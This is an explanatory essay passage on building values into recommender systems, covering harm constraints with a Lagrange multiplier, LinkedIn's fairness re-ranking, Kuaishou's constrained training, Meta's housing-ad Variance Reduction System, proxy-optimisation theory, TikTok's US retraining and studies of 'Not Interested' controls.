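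However, the cases where engagement didn't suffer are a biased sample, because companies tend to launch changes that pass an engagement test and to publish the ones that did well. They are therefore poor evidence of how much engagement a stronger version would lose. Zuckerberg explicitly set such a condition for the reshare change, so the stated value could improve only as far as engagement allowed. A platform could instead set a limit on harmful posts and maximise engagement within that limit.

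## Can a value be written into the ranker as a mathematical constraint?

Maximising engagement within a limit on harm is a constrained optimisation problem. The platform has to pick the items for a feed that

maximise total expected engagement, while keeping total measured harm ≤ limit

A classifier supplies the harm figures. In an invented example, a feed has two slots, the limit on total harm is 0.6, and there are four candidates:

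| Item | Expected engagement | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

Without the limit, the ranker would pick A and B, which have 18 points of engagement and 1.3 of harm. Only three of the six possible pairs stay within the limit. The best of these is B and C, with 14 points of engagement, so the limit reduces engagement by 4 points.

Comparing every possible list is easy with four items but hopeless with thousands. The usual shortcut is to charge for harm instead of forbidding it. The charge per unit of harm is called λ (lambda, or the Lagrange multiplier), and the platform maximises

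total engagement − λ × (total harm − limit)

Since λ × limit is the same for every list, it can't affect which list wins, and we can drop it. What remains is a sum with one term per item, so the ranker can simply sort items by

adjusted score = engagement − λ × harm

At λ = 7, C scores 5.3, B 4.5, A 4.4 and D 4.0, so C and B go into the feed. Checking every pair gave the same choice.

Suppose some value of λ produces a list whose harm exactly equals the limit. Then no other permitted list can have more engagement. Any other permitted list has no more harm, so its penalty is no larger. If it also had more engagement, its adjusted total would be higher and the ranker would have chosen it.

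### What λ means and how to set it

As λ rises, the ranker gives up engagement in steps:

| λ | Items shown | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A and B | 18 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 6.67 | A and C | 16 | 0.9 |
| 6.67 to 8 | B and C | 14 | 0.6 |
| Above 8 | C and D | 10 | 0.1 |

Replacing A with B in the second row loses 2 points of engagement and avoids 0.3 units of harm, or 6.67 points per unit of harm avoided. The ranker makes that swap once λ exceeds 6.67. λ is therefore the most engagement the platform will give up to remove one more unit of harm.

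A platform rarely knows the right price in advance, but it can find it by trial. It measures the harm in its feeds, raises λ if the harm is above the limit, and lowers λ if the harm is below it:

new λ = old λ + step × (measured harm − limit)

λ never goes below zero. With a step of 5, λ moves from 0 to 3.5 and then to 7, where harm is exactly 0.6 and λ stops changing. With a step of 20, it jumps to 14, drops to 4 and shoots up to 18, so the feed swings between too harmful and needlessly tame.

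At any given moment, the adjusted score looks like a score with a hand-set negative weight. The two differ when the posts change. If A's expected engagement rises from 10 to 10.2, a fixed weight of 7 puts A just ahead of B, and total harm rises to 0.9. A platform that fixed the limit instead would raise λ to, say, 7.5 and push A out again.

Sorting by adjusted score can miss the best list. With a harm limit of 0.5, the best pair is B and D, with 12 points of engagement. No value of λ selects this pair, because B outscores C only when λ is below 5, and D outscores C only when λ is above 20. Sorting produces C and D instead, with 10 points. The platform can do better by applying the limit to average harm across many feeds. If it shows B and C in 80% of feeds and C and D in the rest, average harm is 0.5 and average engagement is 13.2.

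But then 80% of feeds are over the limit. That may be acceptable for spam, but a limit on the average across all users is a poor fit for material about eating disorders, because the most vulnerable teenagers could see a great deal of it while the average stayed within the limit.

The method also depends on accurate harm figures. If C's true harm is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the feed of B and C appears to meet the limit of 0.6, but its true harm is 0.9. With the correct figure, C would score 3.2 at λ = 7 and rank last, and the best permitted pair would be B and D.

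These errors don't average out, because the ranker sorts on scores that include them. If the classifier underestimates an item's harm, the item gains λ times the error, or 2.1 points for C. The top of the ranking therefore contains a disproportionate share of these items, and a higher λ increases their extra points.

### After scoring or during training

A platform can apply a constraint after the model has scored the items, by subtracting a penalty for harm from each item's score or by reordering the list. Engineers can change the limit in an afternoon and check every list before anyone sees it, but they can work only with the items that earlier stages fetched.

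Alternatively, they can put the constraint into the model's training objective. A model trained this way can account for consequences that appear several videos later, which a rule for one list cannot. However, changing the limit usually means training again, and a model that met the limit on average in its training data may break it in new feeds.

### Gender balance in LinkedIn's searches

Constraints suit fairness between groups particularly well, because this kind of fairness is a property of a whole list rather than of any one profile. For example, a page of results can contain too few women. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes an early large-scale case, in which LinkedIn changed how its Recruiter tool ranks job candidates.

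LinkedIn used the people who matched a recruiter's search criteria as the benchmark. If 40% of them are women, then women must make up at least 40% of the top results, rounded down to a whole person, however far down the list the recruiter reads. The same rule applies to men. The algorithm fills the list from the top. When one gender is about to fall below its minimum, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum, which is the same share rounded up. In this example, if the highest scorers were all men, the first five places would go to two men, a woman, a man and a woman, in that order.

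This is a hard rule with no λ, so the algorithm enforces the balance however much that lowers the score. LinkedIn tested it for three weeks in 2018 on half of its hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. On average, the more under-represented gender went from having about 77% of the top-100 places that its share of matching candidates implied to having about 99% (the paper reports these as logarithms, −0.259 and −0.011). The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that got a positive reply, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

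The constraint seems to have had very little downside, perhaps because many candidates near the top had similar scores. But the experiment measured messages rather than hires, so it doesn't show whether more women got jobs. The benchmark also reflects any bias in the search itself, so if a recruiter's criteria exclude most qualified women, those women will be missing from the list too.

Geyik and colleagues left the model unchanged for practical reasons. A separate final step works with any model and runs after other business rules that could upset the balance, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. Taking gender out of training is also difficult, because other information about a person can reveal it. Geyik and colleagues describe the final step as a "fail-safe" that can accompany changes to training.

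The researchers proved that their simple algorithm always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more. Combining three gender categories with three age bands makes nine groups. They also designed a more complicated algorithm that always meets the minimums, but its rankings have a somewhat lower average score.

### Kuaishou puts the constraint into training

Kuaishou used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of a sequence of actions. As Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, set it out, the problem is to

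maximise expected watch time over a visit, while the expected total of every other response ≥ its minimum

The other responses include likes, shares and comments. The researchers found that the obvious method, rewarding watch time plus λ times each of these responses, worked badly because every video viewed produces a watch time while the other responses are rare, so a single model that estimates the combined reward learns mostly about watch time.

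In a public dataset of 68 million video views, users commented on only 0.24% of the videos and tapped "hate" on 0.048%. In a simulation with this data, researchers compared several methods with a system that imitated the original recommendations. Simply adding the responses together raised watch time by 1.7% but also raised "hate" responses by 28%. Estimating each response with its own model instead cut "hate" responses by 8.5%. Constraints on harm could run into the same problem, because harm is often rarer than a tap on "hate" and many users don't report it.

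The researchers' own method first trains a separate policy (a rule for choosing what to recommend) for each of the other responses. It then trains the main policy to maximise watch time, with a penalty for differing too much from the first-stage policies. λ now sets the strength of that penalty. In the simulation, this method raised watch time by 2.2% and cut "hate" responses by 19%.

Kuaishou also tested the methods on live users, with these changes relative to its existing ranker:

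| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum with λ | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues say that a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant on the platform. By that standard, the two-stage method clearly increased watch time, shares and downloads, while the drop in comments could be noise. The comparison covered a single day, but Kuaishou judged the result good enough to launch the method fully.

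The method doesn't strictly enforce its constraints. The problem as stated sets a minimum for each response, but the training procedure replaces these minimums with closeness to another policy, so nothing stops comments from falling below a particular number. Adjusting the penalty through λ also doesn't have a simple effect on interactions. In the simulations, a very weak penalty led to fewer interactions, as one would expect, but so did a very strong one, which interfered with learning.

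The minimums also protect other kinds of engagement rather than a stated value. An engineer could replace them with a limit on measured harm, which would change how the trained policy pursues watch time instead of correcting its choices afterwards. But the policy only produces a list of numbers describing the user's preferences. A separate ranking function uses those numbers to pick among candidates that other software has already fetched.

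### Meta's housing adverts

The best-documented constraint on a ranker came from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing adverts. The two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

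"Variance" here has a special meaning. For each advert, Meta compares each group's share of impressions (the times the advert appeared on someone's screen) with the group's eligible share. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts that people in the targeted audience saw over the previous 30 days. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |actual share − eligible share|

If men get 40% of an advert's impressions and women 60%, and the eligible shares are 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the benchmark, Meta would have to move 10% of all the advert's impressions from women to men.

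VRS does this through the auction that decides which advert a person sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. VRS measures the variance while the advert is running, multiplies the bid by a number that makes the advert more or less likely to win, and then measures again. This resembles tuning λ by trial, except that a machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower each bid. VRS changes the score in the auction but not the model that predicts who will click.

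The part of VRS that adjusts bids doesn't receive anyone's race or gender. To measure variance, Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from their surname and postcode.

The settlement doesn't require every advert to meet the benchmark. It sets targets for the share of housing adverts whose variance must be no more than 10% or 5%. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August of that year:

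| Group and maximum variance | Adverts with 300 or more impressions: target | Achieved | Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse had also found it in compliance for the last four months of 2023.

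The reviewer, Guidehouse, is only partly independent. Meta proposed it and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse had to create artificial data to examine how Meta samples users and estimates race. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns someone to a racial group, but accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice.

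### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs, each made up of two copies of the same advert with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. In each pair, they declared one copy as a housing advert, which switched VRS on for that copy. The adverts were for things such as a hair product, golf and university courses.

VRS did what the settlement required. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10% without VRS and always below 10% with it. This evidence is slightly circular, because the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS adverts. VRS had less gender variance to correct, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

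The adverts under VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. These findings don't depend on the estimated benchmark. The two copies ran on separate audiences, so some of the difference could come from competition with other advertisers. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences to reduce that risk.

Constraints normally have some drawback, but it is surprising who is affected here. Advertisers pay more, and fewer people see the advert. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, which Meta's system would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both of the groups being compared saw it less. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting anyone.

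The settlement permits this because it measures shares of impressions. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its impressions are balanced. The researchers recommend counting people instead, and adding a second constraint so that the total number of impressions can't fall.

The targets also count every advert equally, whatever its size. If 81% of adverts must comply, Meta could choose the largest adverts as the 19% that need not. The researchers estimated the effect using about 33,000 political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% of impressions without protection, compared with 19% if the exemptions were random. The researchers don't show that Meta has done this, and political adverts may differ from housing ones. But a reviewer could easily check by comparing the sizes of adverts that comply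 and adverts that don't.

Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend VRS to job and credit adverts, which the settlement doesn't cover. The hair advert's audience was about 43% to 44% Black when the researchers declared it as a housing advert, and 55% to 60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advert, not far below the 60% to 65% without VRS. This suggests that Meta applied a much looser limit where no court was enforcing one, but one advert tested on three audiences is weak evidence about job and credit adverts in general.

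As an alternative, the researchers split each budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In another 36 comparisons, this 2025 method generally reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting by protected characteristics, so Meta would have to split the budgets for them. But the result shows that much of the loss came from how Meta implemented the constraint.

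Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or submit to reviews, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changes their bids, so Meta could loosen the thresholds or switch the system off without advertisers noticing.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy

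VRS balanced impressions, but the number of people reached, which had no target, fell. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a limited resource prevents all of them from rising together. An optimiser maximises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. If the process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still improve the proxy by lowering a left-out attribute a little and using the freed resource to raise a counted one.

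The paper's example is a recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. The proxy for overall value counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the optimiser raises these two together, the total climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and then falls to 14.1, with the first two at 7.07 and the last two at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so a manager who watched only the proxy would miss the fall in overall value.

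A stronger theorem in the paper shows that overall value can fall without limit. It requires that at least one left-out attribute can drop very low, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy or stops the optimiser.

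Taken literally, the stronger theorem is too pessimistic about recommenders. A ranker can only choose among posts that exist, users can leave, and companies revise their formulas. Improving one attribute also doesn't always worsen another. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, it reduced misinformation without reducing activity. The milder result applies better to recommenders. Anything left out of the objective and the limits is at risk whenever sacrificing it would increase engagement.

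The result doesn't apply if the constraint covers everything that the optimiser might reduce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every attribute missing from the proxy must stay at its starting level, and the proxy values the included attributes correctly, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The choice of level still matters. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 keeps the total at 16. A minimum of 5 for each allows a total of 20, the best possible. A minimum of 5 for diversity alone produces a total of 17.2, with well-being at zero.

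To write such a constraint, a platform would need a complete list of what matters and a way to measure everything on it. If it had both, it could have put everything in the objective from the start. Measurement errors also count as omissions. The optimiser can't account for the 0.3 of harm that the classifier misses in item C, just as it can't account for an attribute left off the list.

The paper's other solution is to keep revising the proxy. Each round can bring a real improvement if people choose the attributes that matter most at the moment and replace the proxy before the world has changed much. The optimiser must also avoid wasting resources and work slowly enough for people to keep up. Retuning λ is not this kind of revision, because it changes the weight given to harms the platform already measures but adds no new harms to the proxy.

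A limit on harm also doesn't correct mistakes in the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In its central example, reaching the goal earns a reward of M but leads to a long wait before the next chance. The proxy wrongly gives a reward of M/20 for each moment spent on the step before the goal. If the wait is much longer than 20 moments, staying on that step earns more on average, so the optimiser never goes on to the goal. The paper isn't about recommenders, but opening an app is often a similar step towards something like hearing from a friend. A ranker rewarded each time someone opened the app could score well without ever showing the friend's news, even if it showed no harmful posts.

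## Does retraining change what a ranker pursues?

Retraining changes a model's parameters, which filters and new score weights leave alone, so it sounds like the most thorough way to make a ranker follow a value. How much it changes what the ranker pursues depends on what engineers alter before they train the model again. To train a model that predicts behaviour, they look for the parameters that give the smallest

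average of loss(prediction, label) over all logged examples

A training example is one occasion when the system showed a person an item. The label is the right answer for that example, such as 1 if the person replied and 0 if they didn't. The loss, which training minimises, is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Engineers can retrain the system with new examples, new labels or a new loss.

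Platforms constantly supply their models with new examples. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the models behind Facebook's recommendations change frequently as the system learns. This keeps predictions accurate as tastes shift, but the models still predict the same outcomes. In the earlier scoring example, post C, the insult, had a 12% chance of a reply and scored 1.02. If retraining on last month's logs lowers that estimate to 11%, the score falls to 0.92 and the insult still ranks first by a wide margin.

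New labels can do much more. Suppose the platform asks a sample of people whether they were glad they had replied, and counts a reply only if they say yes. All the replies to the photograph were welcome, but only 3% of viewers would leave a reply they were glad of on the argument or the insult. With the original weights, the scores become:

| Post | Any reply counts | Only welcome replies count |
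|---|---|---|
| A (photograph) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B (argument) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C (insult) | 1.02 | 0.12 |

The photograph now comes first. No weight has changed, but the ranker is pursuing a different thing under the same name.

In 2022 Meta described a model that learns from "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook. Taps on these buttons produce far fewer examples than the billions that come from likes and other interactions. But some users liked a post and then asked to see less of that kind, and a model trained only on likes will misjudge what those users want, however many likes it learns from. Tapping "Show more" also directly raised a post's ranking score for a time, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*.

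The third option is to change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. This is often the wrong change for a model that only predicts behaviour. If engineers penalised X's Phoenix for predicting replies to insults, it would predict less accurately, and lowering the reply weight would be simpler. A new objective matters more when training produces the policy that chooses items, as in Kuaishou's constrained system. That policy is trained to pursue a reward, so changing the reward changes its aim.

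### What the logs leave out

All of these methods usually start from the platform's own logs, which contain users' reactions only to items the system showed them.

Suppose a group of users would like 10% of cooking videos and 12% of gardening videos. The ranker shows them 50 gardening videos, gets three likes and estimates the rate at 6%. (A result that low or lower would occur about 13% of the time.) It therefore shows only cooking videos from then on. Engineers retrain the model every night, and after a month they have 100,000 new examples, all about cooking. The model's estimate for cooking is now almost exact, but its estimate for gardening is still 6%. More data from the same ranker will never correct that estimate, because the ranker no longer shows gardening videos.

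The standard remedy is exploration, which means giving some places in the feed to items the ranker wouldn't have picked. After 1,000 gardening videos, the estimate would probably be within two percentage points of the truth. Engineers can also correct for uneven exposure by weighting each example by

1 / probability that the system would show the item

An item with a 1% chance of appearing then counts a hundred times when it does appear. But if an item has no chance of appearing, there are no examples of it to weight, and the formula would divide by zero.

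Filters, by design, leave the model without data on how users react to blocked videos. A platform can't ethically fill that gap by showing dieting videos to randomly chosen teenagers. The model therefore has to estimate reactions to blocked videos from similar ones that got past the filter, which may well be the subtle, engaging kind. If the filter later fails, as Facebook's demotions did in 2021, the model will rank the newly visible videos by those estimates.

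Engineers can build a filter's decisions into the ranker by using them as training labels. For example, they could enter each blocked video in the training data as if the viewer had reported it. The next model would then predict reports on similar videos and rank those videos lower, even with the filter switched off. This puts the value into the model's parameters, but it also copies the filter's mistakes, and the model no longer predicts what these viewers would really do.

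### TikTok's promise to retrain in the United States

TikTok's promise to retrain its recommender, the best-known promise of this kind, came out of a dispute over ownership. A 2024 law required ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to give up control of the app's American operations or see it banned. On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced a joint venture with a majority of American investors. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The company said the venture "will retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm on U.S. user data" (quoted in Zahn, 2026, *What does the finalized TikTok deal mean for what users see*).

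In that sentence, TikTok promised new examples but not new labels or a new objective. Experts who spoke to Zahn expected the venture to keep ByteDance's underlying algorithm while the mix of videos shifted towards American tastes. The feed would still be designed to hold people's attention, but it would be trained on data from Americans instead of viewers worldwide.

Lawmakers worried instead that China's government could use the recommender to spread propaganda. Whether retraining would help depends on where any slant is. New training data wouldn't remove a slant written into a rule or a score weight, but training a fresh model could weaken one in the parameters. However, American users' data records their reactions to feeds the old model picked, so a topic that model suppressed would have few examples in the new training set too. Engineers would need exploration as well as American data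 to fix that.

Within days of the deal, users accused TikTok's new owners of hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed the algorithm since the investors took over, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Eight academics checked the accusations using more than 100,000 videos. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) describes how they compared posts and views for political keywords, such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", with those for "recipe" and "oscar".

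Posts on every topic fell almost to zero on 25 January, and views also fell sharply. Posting about the raids and shootings recovered within about a day. This pattern fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage during a severe winter storm much better than it fits political censorship, because a censor would have had little reason to suppress non-political posts such as recipes.

The researchers were cautious about how much this rules out, because they couldn't see anyone's For You feed and a keyword count mixes posts from all sides. If videos criticising the raids lost a third of their views and videos defending them gained the same number, the total for "ice" would not change. The data also ended on 29 January, a week after the deal, so the study tested for sudden suppression, not for the effects of retraining. One of the researchers, Benjamin Guinaudeau, told NPR that outsiders currently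 have no way to verify what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm.

On 6 March the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm on American data. The Office of Legal Counsel used the letter as evidence in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion on whether federal employees could have TikTok on their work phones. The opinion's summary, dated 16 July, states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but it relies on the March letter, which described work still in progress. The lawyers were interpreting a statute, so they did not need to measure whether users' feeds had changed.

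Others dispute how independent the venture is. Sifaoui (2026), in *The TikTok saga*, writes that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or prevent updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. If that is right, the venture could retrain the model faithfully on American data and later receive an update that changes the model's objective. Investors in TikTok's competitors have gone to court over the deal, and a former TikTok employee wants to join them. Their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, alleges in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that ByteDance and the American company still have a deep operational relationship, which the 2024 law forbids. The people making these allegations have a financial interest in the result, but the company's lawyer has an interest too, and outsiders have little evidence to check either account.

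### Skipping and "Not Interested"

A tap on "Not Interested" can change recommendations in two ways. A model like Phoenix takes the user's recent history as input for each prediction, so the tap can change the next batch of recommendations without changing any parameters. Later, the tap becomes a label in the logs, and the next round of training adjusts the parameters for everybody. An outside observer can't separate the two effects, but can measure how much the feed changes and whether the change lasts.

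In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation studied more than 20,000 volunteers who used YouTube. It estimated that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more controlled test on TikTok's mobile app, using automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Their main innovation was to clone an account by recording the data it sent to TikTok about the videos it watched, then sending the same data from several new accounts. TikTok treated the copies as if they had watched those videos and recommended similar amounts of cooking content to each. The researchers could then make the copies behave differently and attribute any large difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

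GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched those of a majority of four human raters about 95% of the time. It missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking are probably somewhat higher than reported.

In a first test, cloned accounts that had shown an interest in cooking went through 200 more videos each, with two accounts for each behaviour:

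| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Keep watching them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Mark them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos, and pressing "Not Interested" cut it by 84%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an unpersonalised feed. The button's effect is stronger than it looks in the table, because those accounts watched each cooking video before objecting to it. TikTok evidently gave the objection more weight than the viewing.

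The main experiment had fifteen runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every on-topic video in its feed while skipping the rest. In the second, two clones of that account skipped everything and two others marked on-topic videos "Not Interested". In the third, one account from each pair carried on as before and the other started watching the topic again.

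"Not Interested" did significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. The third phase tested whether the effect lasted. Kaplan and colleagues counted it as a relapse when the account that resumed watching got significantly more on-topic videos than its partner.

| Topic | Share of an unpersonalised feed | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
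|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In total, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". This suggests that "Not Interested" works better, but the sample is small. If the two signals were equally good at keeping the topic away, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent).

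The threshold for a relapse was also high. If the account that kept objecting saw 10 on-topic videos out of 200, its partner had to see at least 25 for the difference to count as a relapse. In that case, 24 betting videos in the partner's feed would not count, though a person trying to give up gambling might consider that a relapse.

The lower relapse rate after "Not Interested" than after skipping may reflect a shortage of videos on the topic more than any lasting record of what the user asked for. An account can resume watching a topic only if videos about it appear, and "Not Interested" leaves fewer of them to start from. The researchers stopped the second phase at 200 videos partly because more negative feedback might have left nothing to watch in the third. The same shortage could explain the difference between topics, since an unpersonalised feed has about 17 cooking videos in 200 but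 only three about betting.

Automated accounts are also more predictable than people. These accounts never liked, shared or commented on videos, and never followed anyone. They objected to every on-topic video they detected, which few people would have the patience to do. They had no other interests, whereas a person who stops watching fitness videos may start watching films about trains, which would push fitness down further. But people may not find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. The accounts also probably ran before TikTok's change of ownership.

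Kaplan and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict users who say the button doesn't work. A drop from 30.5% to 4.75% is large, but users who asked for no cooking videos still get nine or ten in every 200.

### Asking in plain language

Meta's "Your Algorithm" tool shows users the topics the system has inferred they like, and lets them add or remove some. Instagram tested it for short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, then to the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. On 13 October 2026, Facebook added a box where users can type requests in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", and that recommendations update in real time.

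A language model interprets the request, but the request is only one input to the ranking. Meta says it combines instructions with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). An added topic gets extra weight for a limited period, according to Meta's engineering blog (cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). This makes sense for a new interest. Someone who has just taken up gardening has no history of watching gardening videos, so a model that relies on history would rank those videos low. After a few weeks, the person's behaviour can show whether the interest was real.

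The same design would work badly for a topic that someone wants removed. Suppose a system keeps a running score for each topic, in which an instruction to remove the topic counts −10, watching a video on it counts +1, and every signal loses 1% of its strength with each later video. After 200 videos, the instruction is worth −10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about −1.3, and two recently watched videos on the topic outweigh it. Nobody at the company would have decided that the instruction should expire, and the user would not be told that it had.

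On Meta's Threads, requests instead expire after three days. Users make them through the "Dear Algo" feature by asking for more or less of something in a public post. Meta didn't disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals or what happens when they conflict, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, wants researchers to test such controls over time. They could check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The cloning method would suit this well if researchers could make it work on Facebook. They could give two accounts the same history, enter "no more betting videos" on only one, and then watch any betting videos that appear on either. Facebook says recommendations update in real time, but that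 covers only the first few minutes of the experiment, and researchers would need weeks to learn whether the change lasts.

### When viewing contradicts an instruction

Suppose a user blocks betting videos in March, but a few get through in April and the user watches three. In its guidance, TikTok tells people that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which favours learning from those views. This approach has some merit, because people do change their minds and many will forget a setting they chose months ago. Vague instructions can also block things the person never meant to exclude.

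Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while softer requests such as "show less" can adapt to behaviour. The reason is again the inversion problem, which is that behaviour doesn't reliably show what people want. People also finish videos that frighten them or that they are checking for accuracy.

How much three views should count depends on who is watching. Suppose that 10% of people who block betting videos want them back a month later, and that those people watch 80% of the ones they see. If everyone else watches 30%, out of curiosity or habit, then

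chance of a changed mind = (0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) ≈ 68%

A platform would have a fair case for lifting the block. But some people block betting because they find it hard to resist. If they watch 70% of the betting videos they see while still wanting to stop, the same calculation gives 14%. Viewing is therefore weakest as evidence for the people who most need the instruction to hold, and the platform usually can't tell which group a user belongs to. (The calculation treats each view as separate evidence, which is generous to the platform, because one bad evening can produce all three.)

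Wrongly lifting a block can also do more harm than wrongly keeping one. If the platform wrongly keeps a block on cooking, the user misses some recipes but can still search for them. If it wrongly lifts a block on betting, the user could lose their savings. This is a reason to let firm instructions take precedence, at least for subjects where people have trouble stopping.

A permanent block has one drawback, the same gap in the logs that affects filters. If it works perfectly, the user never sees the topic in the feed and so can't show renewed interest there. Letting the user choose an end date mostly solves this, because the platform can ask again when the period ends without having to interpret what the user watched in the meantime. It should probably not ask earlier, because a message after the third video offering to bring the topic back could tempt someone who is trying to stop gambling.

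The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, according to Trattner. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duties. Instagram's reset works differently. The app starts to personalise again from whatever the user does next, so a teenager who resets the feed to get away from dieting videos and then lingers on one may have to start over.

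## What do field experiments with re-ranked feeds show?

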